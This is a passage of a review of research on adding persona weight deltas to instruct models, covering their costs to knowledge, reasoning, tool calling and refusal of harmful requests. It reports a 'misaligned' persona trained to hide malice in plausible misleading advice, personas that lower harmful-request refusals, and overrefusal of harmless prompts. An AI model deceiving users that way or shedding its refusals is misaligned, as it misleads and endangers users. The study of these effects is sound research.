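# Capability and refusal costs of adding persona deltas to aligned instruct models

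## What a persona delta is and how its costs are measured

A persona delta is the change in a language model's weights from training on a character, role or personality trait. To make one, a developer trains a chat model on text in the chosen persona and then subtracts the old weights from the new. Anyone who has the delta can add all or part of it to the original chat model to make it more outgoing, for example, or only slightly more outgoing, without further training.

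Adding a persona delta changes the same weights that hold the chat model's knowledge and arithmetic and lead it to refuse dangerous requests. The delta's capability cost is any loss in knowledge, reasoning or instruction following, and its refusal cost is any drop in the share of harmful requests the model refuses. Both are measured against the same model without the delta.

### Instruct models and refusal training

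A language model computes the probability of each possible next word (or piece of a word), given the text so far. The calculation uses billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining sets the weights through many small corrections, each of which makes the model slightly better at predicting the next word of an existing text. After pretraining, a model continues text well but answers questions unreliably.

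Fine-tuning continues the corrections with a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, making those answers more probable. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. An instruct model is a pretrained model that has gone through this kind of training and now follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

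Refusals come from the same procedures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using safety examples in both the supervised and DPO stages of training Meta's Llama 3 models. Some were adversarial prompts that the model should decline, and others were borderline prompts, which look similar but deserve a helpful answer. The developers tracked how often the model broke the safety policy and how often it refused harmless prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach comparable safety, and many persona experiments use models of about the smaller size.

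Refusal is a learned behaviour that is not stored in a separate part of the weights. Some products add a filter in front of the model, but a refusal cost refers only to the model's own behaviour.

### The delta and its scale

The arithmetic comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, who subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of the same model after fine-tuning on a task. For a persona, write θ for the full list of weights:

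φ = θ_persona − θ_instruct

θ′ = θ_instruct + αφ

Here φ is the delta, α is the scale, and θ′ is the edited model. A model with three weights shows what the scale does.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| Persona-trained model | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
| Delta φ | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Edited model, α = 0.5 | 0.85 | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| Edited model, α = 1 | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
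| Edited model, α = 2 | 1.00 | −0.70 | −0.06 |

At a scale of 0.5, every weight is halfway between its values in the two models. At 2, every weight has moved twice as far as it did in training, and the third weight has changed sign. No training run produced or checked those values.

At α = 1, the edited model is identical to the persona-trained model because θ_instruct cancels out of the sum. Many papers fine-tune a model on a role and test the result without mentioning a delta, but these are all tests of a persona delta at full strength. They give no direct information about the same delta at half strength.

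The cancellation requires adding the delta back to the model it came from. A delta can also be added to a related model. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) added personality deltas to Korean and Chinese chat models and to a vision-language model, all from the Llama family. Adding a delta to a related model isn't guaranteed to reproduce a model that anyone trained, whatever the value of α. The two models must still share some ancestry. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) explain that a network's internal units can be reordered without changing what it computes, so units at the same position in two independently trained models may do unrelated jobs. Fine-tuning from a shared starting point keeps the positions aligned.

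What a delta contains also depends on which model is subtracted. Sun and colleagues call their starting models "pre-trained", but they used instruct models, so their deltas contain only persona training. If they had subtracted the weights from before instruction training, the deltas would also have included instruction and refusal training.

### LoRA adapters

A full delta is as large as the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes it much smaller. As Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, describe the method, the original weights stay frozen and training learns the update to each chosen weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. The shared inner dimension of the two is the rank, r:

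ΔW = BA

A full update to a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. At rank 64, the two thin matrices have 524,288 entries between them, about 3 percent as many. However, the update can then alter the layer's output in at most 64 independent directions.

An adapter is already a delta, so no subtraction is needed. Scaling it means multiplying the product ΔW by α, since multiplying both thin matrices by 2 would quadruple the update. LoRA software also has a training setting called α. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists it as 128 with a rank of 64. That setting is part of how the adapter was made and is unrelated to the scale at which someone later adds it.

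### How Sun and colleagues built their deltas

The *Personality Vector* study is a useful running example because its method is simple. It starts from the Big Five, the broad dimensions that psychologists use to describe personality: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and dependability), extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and distress). Each dimension has a high and a low pole, which makes ten conditions.

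For each condition, Sun and colleagues took 10,000 dialogues from Big5-Chat, a dataset of 100,000 conversations sorted by pole. They ran supervised fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for three epochs (passes through the data). Training one condition took about 40 minutes on two data-centre GPUs. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned weights to get ten deltas per model, then added each delta back at 20 scales from 0.1 to 2.0.

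To check that the training had worked, they interviewed each model with the 44 items of a standard Big Five questionnaire and had GPT-4o score the replies from 1 to 5. On a sample, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.92 with human raters' scores. Llama's extraversion score was 2.80 before training, 4.48 after training on the high pole and 1.95 after training on the low pole. Its agreeableness score started at 4.24 and rose only to 4.69 after high-pole training, but fell to 1.33 after low-pole training.

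An instruct model is already agreeable, so a delta can lower its agreeableness much further than it can raise it. Two deltas at the same α may therefore change the persona by different amounts. If the low-agreeableness delta harms capability or refusal more than the high-agreeableness one, some of the difference may come from the larger change in persona.

### Kinds of persona delta

Sun and colleagues' deltas are trait deltas, which shift one dimension of personality and leave the rest of the character unspecified. Baines and colleagues (2026) also made trait deltas in *Persona Cartography*, using LoRA adapters that each amplify or suppress one Big Five trait. They covered six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, the widest size range among these studies.

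A single-character delta comes from training on one figure, with that figure's voice, history and opinions. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on a different role from the RoleBench dataset, from Stephen Hawking to Freddy Krueger. They studied fine-tuned models, so all their results are at α = 1. The eleven assistants of Maiya and colleagues are a related case. Each follows about ten first-person statements of character, which make it, for example, sarcastic, loving or deliberately malicious. These assistants have no fictional biography and remain AI assistants, but each delta carries a whole manner and set of values instead of a single trait.

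General role-play deltas come from training on many characters at once, so that the model can play whichever part a prompt assigns. The delta therefore holds a skill rather than a fixed personality. Results for one kind of persona delta may not apply to another. A villain's delta may lower refusals because villains talk that way, whereas a general role-play delta might lower them because its training rewards staying in character whatever the request.

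### Tests of capability and refusal

The same few benchmarks recur throughout this literature.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge, through multiple-choice questions on 57 school, university and professional subjects |
| GSM8K | Multi-step reasoning, through grade-school mathematics word problems |
| IFEval | Obedience to instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format |
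| AlpacaEval | Quality of answers to open-ended instructions, as a judge model rates them against a reference |
| AdvBench | Refusal of 520 harmful instructions |
| HEx-PHI | Refusal of 330 harmful instructions of kinds that AI companies' usage policies forbid |
| BeaverTails | Safety of responses to harmful questions across 14 risk categories |
| CoCoNot | Compliance with requests that a model should not simply fulfil, harmful ones among them |
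| WildJailbreak | Compliance with harmful prompts, including disguised ones, and refusal of harmless lookalikes |

Capability scores are less reliable than they look. On MMLU, Maiya and colleagues report standard errors of a little over three points, so an apparent two-point drop from adding a persona may be noise. Baines and colleagues point out that a persona that favors long answers may fail to give the single letter a multiple-choice scorer expects, which would lower its score even if its knowledge were intact. Conversely, if the scorer only compares the probabilities of the listed answers, as Maiya and colleagues' did, a model could keep its score even if its free-form writing deteriorated badly.

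The basic measure of refusals is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each reply was a refusal. The starting rate depends on the test. Before any role-play training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 98.5 percent of AdvBench, 95.3 percent of HEx-PHI and 91.4 percent of their BeaverTails sample, so a drop in the refusal rate means little unless both rates come from the same prompts. Papers also report drops differently. A drop from 80 to 60 percent can be given as 20 percentage points or as a quarter of the original rate. Zhao and colleagues report drops relative to the original rate.

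Whether a reply counts as a refusal is separate from whether it is safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues studied LoRA fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, without personas, and found that their models often gave safe answers to harmful questions without refusing. After training on a multiple-choice science test, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered harmful questions with single letters. Llama Guard, a classifier that flags unsafe replies, marked many of those letters as unsafe, so the results recorded a loss of coherence as a loss of safety.

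The choice of prompts can reverse a conclusion about safety. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Persona deltas can also make replies less coherent, especially at large scales, so a refusal rate from an automatic judge is somewhat doubtful until someone has read the replies.

### Overrefusal

A model that refuses every request has a perfect refusal rate but is useless. Refusing harmless requests is called overrefusal, a known side effect of refusal training. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refusing a benign request from XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

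A persona can move the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in the same direction. Suppose a timid persona raises refusals of harmful requests from 90 to 97 percent and refusals of harmless ones from 5 to 40 percent. The model now refuses more of both and is worse at telling them apart, since the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 85 points to 57. The rate for harmful requests alone would look like a gain in safety. Other personas lower both rates by making the model more compliant in general. For this reason, Baines and colleagues plot harmful compliance on WildJailbreak beside refusals of its benign prompts.

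### Control adapters

Even when both rates are known, a comparison with the instruct model cannot show what caused the change. Besides teaching a persona, the training exposes the model to thousands of dialogues in a certain format and from a certain source, and benign fine-tuning can shift safety by itself.

The deltas of Sun and colleagues show signs of such a shared ingredient. Cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, was above 0.3 across their ten deltas, even though the ten include opposite poles of every trait. They also tried subtracting deltas. In their printed scores, all ten subtractions lowered the trait, in one case by only 0.05. This conflicts with their report that subtraction reversed the traits, since subtracting a low-openness delta, for example, should raise openness. Some replies became disclaimers about being an AI without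 feelings. Sun and colleagues suggest that subtraction was removing general conversational ability along with the trait.

A control adapter, trained by the same procedure but with no target trait, separates the effect of the trait from the effect of the training. Baines and colleagues made theirs with instructions not to vary on any of the Big Five, and it still changed the model. On a test of whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct apologises after a user wrongly corrects it, the control had almost as large an effect as the adapter for high agreeableness. Without the control, nearly all of that adapter's effect would have been mistaken for an effect of agreeableness.

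Suppose an instruct model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests, the control version 90 and the persona version 75. The refusal cost is 20 points. Anyone using the persona model gets the full drop, but only about 15 points of it come from the persona. The split is approximate because the control may not be neutral. As Baines and colleagues acknowledge, an instruction to hold every trait steady could itself shift the traits.

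A random delta of matching size tests whether any disturbance that large would do the damage. In an experiment by Ilharco and colleagues on GPT-2, subtracting a delta trained on toxic text cut toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, while a random delta left the rate at 4.8 percent, so the reduction depended on the delta's direction and not on size alone. However, a random delta cannot replace a control adapter, because it contains none of the side effects of training.

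## Effects on knowledge and reasoning

At full strength (α = 1), the deltas of friendly or neutral characters usually move scores on knowledge and reasoning tests by a few points, sometimes upward. The large losses occur with a 2-billion-parameter model, with preference training that contrasts opposite personalities, and with characters who would give bad answers. All the results below concern either persona deltas themselves at full strength or persona prompts, which describe the character in the model's input without changing its weights.

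### Benign and malicious characters

Maiya and colleagues trained whole characters in three stages. They first wrote a constitution for each character, a short list of first-person statements that defines it. For example, the humorous assistant's constitution commits it to some levity even on serious subjects.

The next stage transfers the character from a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air. This teacher is given the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The student, which is the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-3-4B, answers the same prompts without it. DPO then makes the teacher's answers more probable relative to the student's own. Some prompts are meant to bring out the character, and the rest come from LIMA, a general instruction dataset. The training objective also penalizes drift in the student's word probabilities.

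In the last stage, the student generates 10,000 replies to ten reflective prompts, such as a request for a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it plays both sides. One pass of supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts strengthens the character. Each of the two training stages produces a rank-64 adapter, and the released delta is a linear merge of the two.

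Maiya and colleagues made eleven personas this way and tested three for capability. The "flourishing" assistant is candid and puts humanity's wellbeing first, the "loving" one is gentle and supportive, and the "misaligned" one hides malice in advice that looks helpful. The researchers ran MMLU and four other tests. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, WinoGrande involves working out which noun a pronoun refers to, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and ARC Challenge contains school science questions. The table gives each persona's change in score from the original model, in percentage points.

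| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, flourishing | −3.0 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, loving | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned | −11.8 | −3.8 | −4.1 | −17.3 | −13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, flourishing | −6.8 | +10.7 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, loving | −7.3 | +10.5 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
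| Qwen2.5-7B, misaligned | −19.1 | +7.7 | −1.0 | −6.3 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, flourishing | +0.6 | +1.5 | +6.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, loving | +2.7 | +3.4 | +5.3 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, misaligned | −8.1 | +0.6 | +3.7 | −9.7 | −3.8 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training has "little to no effect" on general capabilities, with one notable exception, the misaligned persona. This is roughly right for the two benign personas, but it understates the effect in two places.

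Qwen scored about 7 points lower on TruthfulQA with each of the two benign personas. Each score has a standard error of 1.2, so the drops are very unlikely to be chance. They are almost equal, which suggests that they come from something in the shared training rather than from either character. A control adapter could have shown whether this is right, but Maiya and colleagues compared their personas only with the original models.

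On Llama, both benign personas scored lower on all five tests. The standard error printed for MMLU, more than three points, is probably an average of the errors for its 57 separate subjects. The whole test has about 14,000 questions, which gives it a standard error of about 0.4 points. If the printed figure is such an average, Llama's drops of 2 and 3 points on MMLU are probably real rather than noise.

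All three Qwen personas (loving, candid and malicious) improved by 8 to 11 points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what pronouns refer to. Probably the original Qwen model handled the test's format badly and any further training of this kind helped, since such different personas are unlikely to have all taught the model this skill.

The misaligned persona lost far more points than the others, especially on tests that depend on factual recall. Maiya and colleagues suggest that this may be by design, because the persona's constitution tells it to offer plausible but misleading information, and many of its training examples are therefore subtly wrong answers to LIMA questions. Qwen's results fit this explanation well. Its misaligned version lost 19 points on TruthfulQA but less than 1 on MMLU, so it had kept its school and university knowledge while coming to favour popular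 falsehoods. Llama's misaligned version lost 13.5 points on MMLU after the same training, and we can't tell from the scores whether it lost knowledge or gave wrong answers deliberately.

### Single traits

In *Persona Cartography*, deltas that change one personality trait mostly did little damage, as might be expected of a narrower change than a whole character. Baines and colleagues trained ten trait adapters, one to amplify and one to suppress each of the Big Five, along with their control. They adapted Maiya and colleagues' method but used much simpler constitutions. Under each constitution, the model must adopt one pole of a trait, reject the other, and not vary on the remaining four traits.

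Baines and colleagues also had the teacher write both the preferred and the rejected answers. In the original method, the teacher writes only the preferred answers and the student writes the rejected ones, so DPO can pick up any difference between the two models, including differences unrelated to character. The researchers found that their version changed the target trait more cleanly and had weaker side effects on other traits.

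In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues ran MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and MMLU alone on Qwen3 at 8 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion. Single adapters lowered scores only slightly, and often not at all. The abstract limits this claim to "moderate scales", since larger multiples of the same deltas do lower scores. The GSM8K result is weaker evidence about reasoning than usual because the paper lists GSM8K among its multiple-choice tests, whereas the standard version requires the model to work out the answer itself. Picking the right number from a list is easier than deriving it, and a model could keep picking correctly after getting worse at deriving answers.

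Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*. They trained rank-64 adapters for the high pole of each trait on Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also tried prompting the models with examples of all five personalities and an instruction to adopt one. The table gives the changes in MMLU scores in percentage points.

| High trait | Gemma-2-2B, adapter | Gemma-2-2B, prompt | Llama-3-8B, adapter | Llama-3-8B, prompt |
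|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0 | −6 | −1 | −1 |
| Agreeableness | −13 | −7 | −3 | −1 |
| Neuroticism | −15 | −8 | −1 | 0 |
| Openness | −9 | −7 | −2 | −2 |
| Conscientiousness | +1 | −7 | +1 | −4 |
| Mean | −7.2 | −7.0 | −1.2 | −1.6 |

These scores come from single runs on 350 questions, 50 from each of seven subjects. Each score has a standard error of up to 2.7 points, so the changes on Llama could easily be chance. Gemma's losses of 13 and 15 points are too large to be explained by chance. The same training recipe therefore seriously damaged Gemma, the smaller model, for some traits, but did little or no damage to Llama.

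Handa and colleagues also used GAIA, a test of multi-step general-assistant tasks. All five Gemma adapters scored 4 to 8 points below baseline, while none of the Llama adapters scored below baseline. The test had only 53 questions, so each is worth nearly 2 points and the Gemma losses represent two to four questions per adapter.

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the largest model in this group, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with all ten trait poles. They also created the dialogue dataset that Sun and colleagues later used for their deltas. They trained text generators on 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with the writers' Big Five scores, then used the generators to steer a language model's replies in 10,000 everyday social scenarios. They trained LoRA adapters on the resulting dialogues, some by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and some by DPO.

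The reasoning tests cover social situations, mathematics, common sense, resistance to false beliefs, and general knowledge and reasoning. The unmodified 70-billion-parameter model averaged 54.5 across these five areas. During testing, the trained models also received a prompt naming their trait and its level, so the SFT and DPO columns below show the combined effect of a delta and a short persona prompt.

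| Personality | Prompt only | SFT delta | DPO delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| High openness | 54.0 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| Low openness | 53.7 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| High conscientiousness | 47.9 | 60.9 | 53.1 |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.9 | 56.9 | 42.2 |
| High extraversion | 50.9 | 60.0 | 47.5 |
| Low extraversion | 49.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 |
| High agreeableness | 53.6 | 60.4 | 49.7 |
| Low agreeableness | 50.5 | 57.2 | 51.3 |
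| High neuroticism | 42.0 | 58.7 | 36.9 |
| Low neuroticism | 54.7 | 61.2 | 57.5 |

Every SFT model beat the untouched model, and Li and colleagues conclude that training on their dialogues can improve reasoning. But nearly all of the improvement comes from the two commonsense tests, where the untouched model scored 53.7 and the ten SFT models scored between 73 and 80. The training dialogues were single-turn and about social situations, so such a large gain for every personality probably means that training fixed some problem with how the model answered those tests. In the other four areas, the SFT models did a little better in social reasoning and mathematics, and all ten did worse on resistance to false beliefs and on general reasoning. Their average over these four areas was 54.8, the same as the untouched model's, so the SFT deltas neither helped nor hurt much overall.

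Li and colleagues also found that models with high conscientiousness, high agreeableness or low neuroticism reasoned better than models with the opposite traits, and they note that these patterns resemble findings about people. The evidence is fairly strong for conscientiousness and neuroticism, where the gap has the same sign in all three columns, but weak for extraversion. They report that less extraverted models generally reason better, but the difference is only 1 point for the SFT models and goes the other way for prompting. The resemblance to people need not mean that the model's ability has changed, since a model that has learned how careless people write may simply answer carelessly.

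### Deltas compared with persona prompts

Users can get a chat model to play a character by describing the character in a prompt instead of adding a delta, so the useful comparison is often between these two methods. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either.

Handa and colleagues recommend prompting where capability matters most and say that adapters consistently reduce capability more, but their MMLU scores only partly support this. On Gemma, the average loss was 7.2 points for adapters and 7.0 for prompts. The adapters' effects varied much more by trait, from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 15, while every prompt lowered the score by between 6 and 8. On Llama, prompts lowered the score slightly more on average than adapters did. The clearest evidence for prompting comes from GAIA on Gemma, where prompts raised the score by 8 points on average and adapters lowered it by nearly 6, a difference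 of about seven questions out of 53.

The two methods are also hard to rank because Handa and colleagues measured each against its own baseline, which for prompting was a neutral prompt. They warn against comparing results across runs for this reason, and ranking the methods would require such a comparison.

A classifier of personality in text scored adapters higher than prompting on average, but most of their lead came from agreeableness. The agreeableness adapter raised Gemma's score by 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the prompt raised it by 0.50. For the other four traits on Gemma, prompting did slightly better.

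On the 70-billion-parameter model, again leaving out the commonsense tests, Li and colleagues' prompted models averaged 47.6, about 7 points below the untouched model, while the SFT models showed no loss. The SFT models also received a trait prompt, so the delta seems to have prevented most of the harm a persona prompt would otherwise do. One possible reason is that a model trained on a personality may express it more easily, or at least with fewer exaggerated flourishes that get in the way of the answer. The DPO models had no such protection on average. Li and colleagues did not report results for their deltas without a prompt, so the effect of the delta alone on this model is unknown.

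For longer replies, Maiya and colleagues had a judge model choose the more coherent of two answers to each of 500 ordinary prompts, keeping only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers changed. Their character-trained models beat prompted versions of the same characters 89 percent of the time on Llama, 93 percent on Qwen and 57 percent on Gemma. The prompted characters tended to overact. These figures only rank the two methods, and showing how much either one reduces coherence would require a comparison with the original model's replies.

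### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways, so no single explanation can account for the whole disagreement, but some of the common explanations look more convincing than others.

Li and colleagues provide the best comparison of training objectives, because they used the same model and dialogues for SFT and DPO. For high neuroticism, the SFT model averaged 58.7 and the DPO model 36.9. In mathematics alone, the scores were 59.4 and 22.1. Unlike SFT, their DPO trains the model away from calm replies to the same prompts, and solving a mathematics problem probably requires a calm, orderly reply.

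Maiya et al. and Baines et al. both used DPO and found small losses for most personas, so DPO does not always cause large losses. Their method also includes general instruction prompts, a penalty on drift and a later stage of supervised fine-tuning, any of which might limit the losses.

**The learning rate.** This setting controls the size of each correction in training. Handa and colleagues used 0.0002, and Maiya and colleagues evidently used 0.00005 (they print 5⁻⁵). This difference alone doesn't show whether the higher rate caused Gemma's losses, because LoRA software usually multiplies the adapter's output by its α setting divided by the rank. That multiplier was 0.25 for Handa and colleagues and 2 for Maiya and colleagues, so each step in Handa and colleagues' training probably moved the model less despite the higher rate. They also used batches of 2 examples instead of 32, which makes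 the corrections noisier and more numerous. Comparing the sizes of the finished deltas would be more informative than comparing learning rates.

**Model size.** Handa and colleagues' results suggest that small models lose more, since their 2-billion-parameter model lost much more than their 8-billion-parameter one, but the two models also come from different companies and were trained differently. In Maiya and colleagues' results, the benign personas lowered MMLU scores less for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma than for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Size may well matter, but these comparisons can't isolate its effect. Baines and colleagues have better evidence, on what happens when the deltas grow, because they tested several sizes within the same family.

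Maiya and colleagues scored the probabilities of the listed answers, with no written reasoning. Baines and colleagues likewise read the probabilities of the answer letters. Handa and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning step by step and used GPT-4.1 Mini to extract the final answer. A persona has many more chances to interfere in written reasoning, where it can ramble, joke or refuse to commit to an answer. Probability scoring avoids these problems, as well as the risk of a reply being cut off. Handa and colleagues' settings for the prompted runs limit each reply to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. If the same limit applied to MMLU, a talkative character could have run out of space before reaching its answer.

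**Answering in character.** The persona prompts give the strongest evidence that a low score need not mean lost ability. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 59.8 in mathematics with no persona, 32.1 with a prompt for low conscientiousness, and 29.1 with one for high neuroticism. The prompts changed no weights, so the drop did not come from lost mathematical ability. A delta for a careless or anxious character could lower scores in the same way while leaving the underlying skill intact.

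Not every low score fits this account. The prompt for low extraversion reduced the mathematics score to 33.4, although introversion does not imply poor mathematical ability. The model may have given terse answers and skipped the working. The SFT and DPO models for the same trait scored 64.7 and 62.7, so the drop came from that prompt rather than from introversion itself.

A persona model's wrong answer is just as bad for the user whether the model is playing its character or has lost the skill, but the remedies differ. If the model still has the skill, telling it to set the character aside for a calculation might recover the right answer, whereas damage to the skill would require a smaller delta or different training. Among the eight characters that Maiya and colleagues left out of their capability tests, the remorseful and impulsive assistants seem especially likely to lose points by staying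 in character, because the first constantly plays down its own abilities and the second jumps to conclusions.

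## Effects on instruction following, tool use and factual reliability

A persona model that still answers MMLU questions correctly may no longer call tools properly, follow format instructions or tell users when they are wrong. Multiple-choice tests can miss these losses because the model only has to choose an answer.

The evidence on tool calling comes from a role-play model, and the evidence on factual errors comes from models trained to be warm, both with persona deltas at full strength. The evidence on instruction following comes from models fine-tuned on new facts without any persona, so it shows how fine-tuning can affect instruction following but not how personas usually affect it.

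### Tool calling in KuaiRP

*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (Gan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that play game characters for the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The characters have to hold a conversation and call tools by writing structured requests that the game's software can run.

The developers took 12 characters from a novel and invented 13 more for the same fictional world. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters, and a smaller model played users who changed the subject, made typos, asked about the novel's world or tried to make the character break role. The developers then fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-8B on these dialogues. This produced a general role-play delta that also encodes a good deal of knowledge about that world.

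The fine-tuned model repeated itself, sometimes broke the markup that separates actions from speech, and wrote longer replies as a conversation went on. Gan and colleagues corrected these faults with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A reply scored 1 if its markup was correct, its spoken part had 1 to 100 characters, and none of its sentences closely matched an earlier one. Otherwise it scored 0.

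The table shows the model at different stages of training. The tool-calling scores come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. The last two columns show the model after it was repaired by distillation.

| Score out of 100 | Original | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, stage 1 | Distillation, stage 2 |
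|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, overall | 24.8 | 12.5 | 12.6 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| One call, one function offered | 75.8 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| One call, several functions offered | 95.5 | 94.5 | 96.0 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| Several calls, one function offered | 93.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| Several calls, several functions offered | 89.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 84.5 | 83.5 |
| No call when no function fits | 79.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
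| Knowledge of the novel's world | 1.9 | 38.1 | 34.3 | 9.5 | 32.9 |
| Consistency with the character | 85.1 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 92.1 |

The fine-tuned model could still make a single function call, but it almost never made several in one reply, and it usually called a function even when none suited the request. Perhaps the training taught it to make exactly one call whenever tools were available. If so, the failures came from a learned behavior rather than a lost ability to write calls, which would help explain why the repair worked so well.

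An average can hide this kind of failure. On a separate set of queries from real users, the score fell only from 80.2 to 74.5, even though the model failed every query that needed several calls. The printed percentages imply that there were only about 40 such queries.

Gan and colleagues describe a decline in general abilities, including reasoning and instruction following, but they report scores only for tool calling. In every column, the overall score is a tenth of the sum of three scores: the average for the four kinds of call in the table, the score on user-submitted queries, and the score for making no call when none fits. The leaderboard's multi-turn and agentic tests therefore added nothing to the overall score, either because every version scored zero on them or because the developers didn't run them.

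Reinforcement learning fixed the conversational faults but did not change tool-calling performance. The share of replies with an acceptable length rose from 77 to 100 percent for characters from the novel's world.

Refusals of political requests also rose during fine-tuning, from 82 to 98 percent, and refusals of sexual requests rose from 95 to 98 percent. The developers wanted game characters to avoid these topics, so the scores are weak evidence about refusals of dangerous requests in general. The developers also didn't measure overrefusal.

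### What LoRA learned

Gan and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters, which easily learned the format of the dialogues, including the action markup, the right forms of address for male and female players, and how to follow a character profile. The adapters learned very little about the novel's world, such as its rules and the relationships between its characters. With a higher learning rate they learned more facts but overfitted, and they had no clear advantage over training all the weights.

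The developers blame the adapters' low rank. This is plausible, since a style can shift every reply in much the same way, whereas each new fact has to change the answers to particular questions. However, they give no scores for the adapters and don't say which ranks they tried, so the evidence is weak. An adapter may be enough for a persona that is mainly a manner of speaking, but not for a character who must know an unfamiliar world.

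### Distilling the role-play model into the original

To repair the tool calling, Gan and colleagues trained the original Qwen3-8B, which still called tools well, to imitate the role-play model. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's word probabilities. The teacher is usually larger and more capable than the student, but here it was the same size and its tool calling was damaged.

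In the first stage, the student writes a reply to a role-play prompt. The teacher then computes how probable it would have found each word, and each word gets a reward:

r = log p_teacher − log p_student

If the student gave a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the reward is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the word less probable. If both gave it 0.5, the reward is zero and the word has almost no effect on the weights. Training therefore changes the student mainly where it writes something the role-play teacher would not.

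This stage restored the overall tool-calling score to 24.8 and kept character consistency at 90.1, but the score for knowledge of the novel was only 9.5. The student almost never produced facts about the novel on its own, so the teacher had almost none to reward.

The second stage uses only prompts about the novel's world. It compares the two models' probabilities for the teacher's 64 most probable next words and moves the student's towards the teacher's, instead of grading the word the student chose. The student can now learn a name it would never have produced. Its knowledge score rose to 32.9, close to the teacher's 34.3, with almost no further change in tool calling.

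A difficulty arises when the student's reply drifts away from anything the teacher would write, because the teacher's predictions then become less reliable. Gan and colleagues reduce the weight of each word according to D, the total disagreement between the models on the words before it:

w = max(0.05, e^(−0.1D))

At D = 10, a word has 0.37 of its full weight, and when D is above about 30, it has the minimum weight of 0.05. The developers credit this weighting with restoring the model's knowledge of the novel, but their 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.86 with and without it. Their 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better with it, scoring 20.0 instead of 17.1.

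The repair shows that a model can play these characters well without losing the ability to make several tool calls at once, but not that distillation was necessary. Distillation used a tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate, so the repaired model may have kept its tool calling partly because its weights moved less. Gan and colleagues didn't compare the repaired model with one that had the original role-play delta added at a lower scale, which would have taken much less compute.

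They also found no similar role-play gains when they repeated the experiments on the newer Qwen3.5-9B. That model was already good at staying in character, and they suspect their training dialogues were out of date.

### Why multiple-choice scores can stay level

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) found in *InstructReplay* that fine-tuning can badly damage a model's written answers while barely affecting its MMLU score. They fine-tuned three chat models of about 4 billion parameters on new facts rather than personas, using short questions and answers based on either engineering documents or recent biomedical articles.

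The table shows average results across the six combinations of model and subject. MATH-500 tests mathematics, BIG-Bench Hard tests difficult reasoning, and HumanEval+ tests programming.

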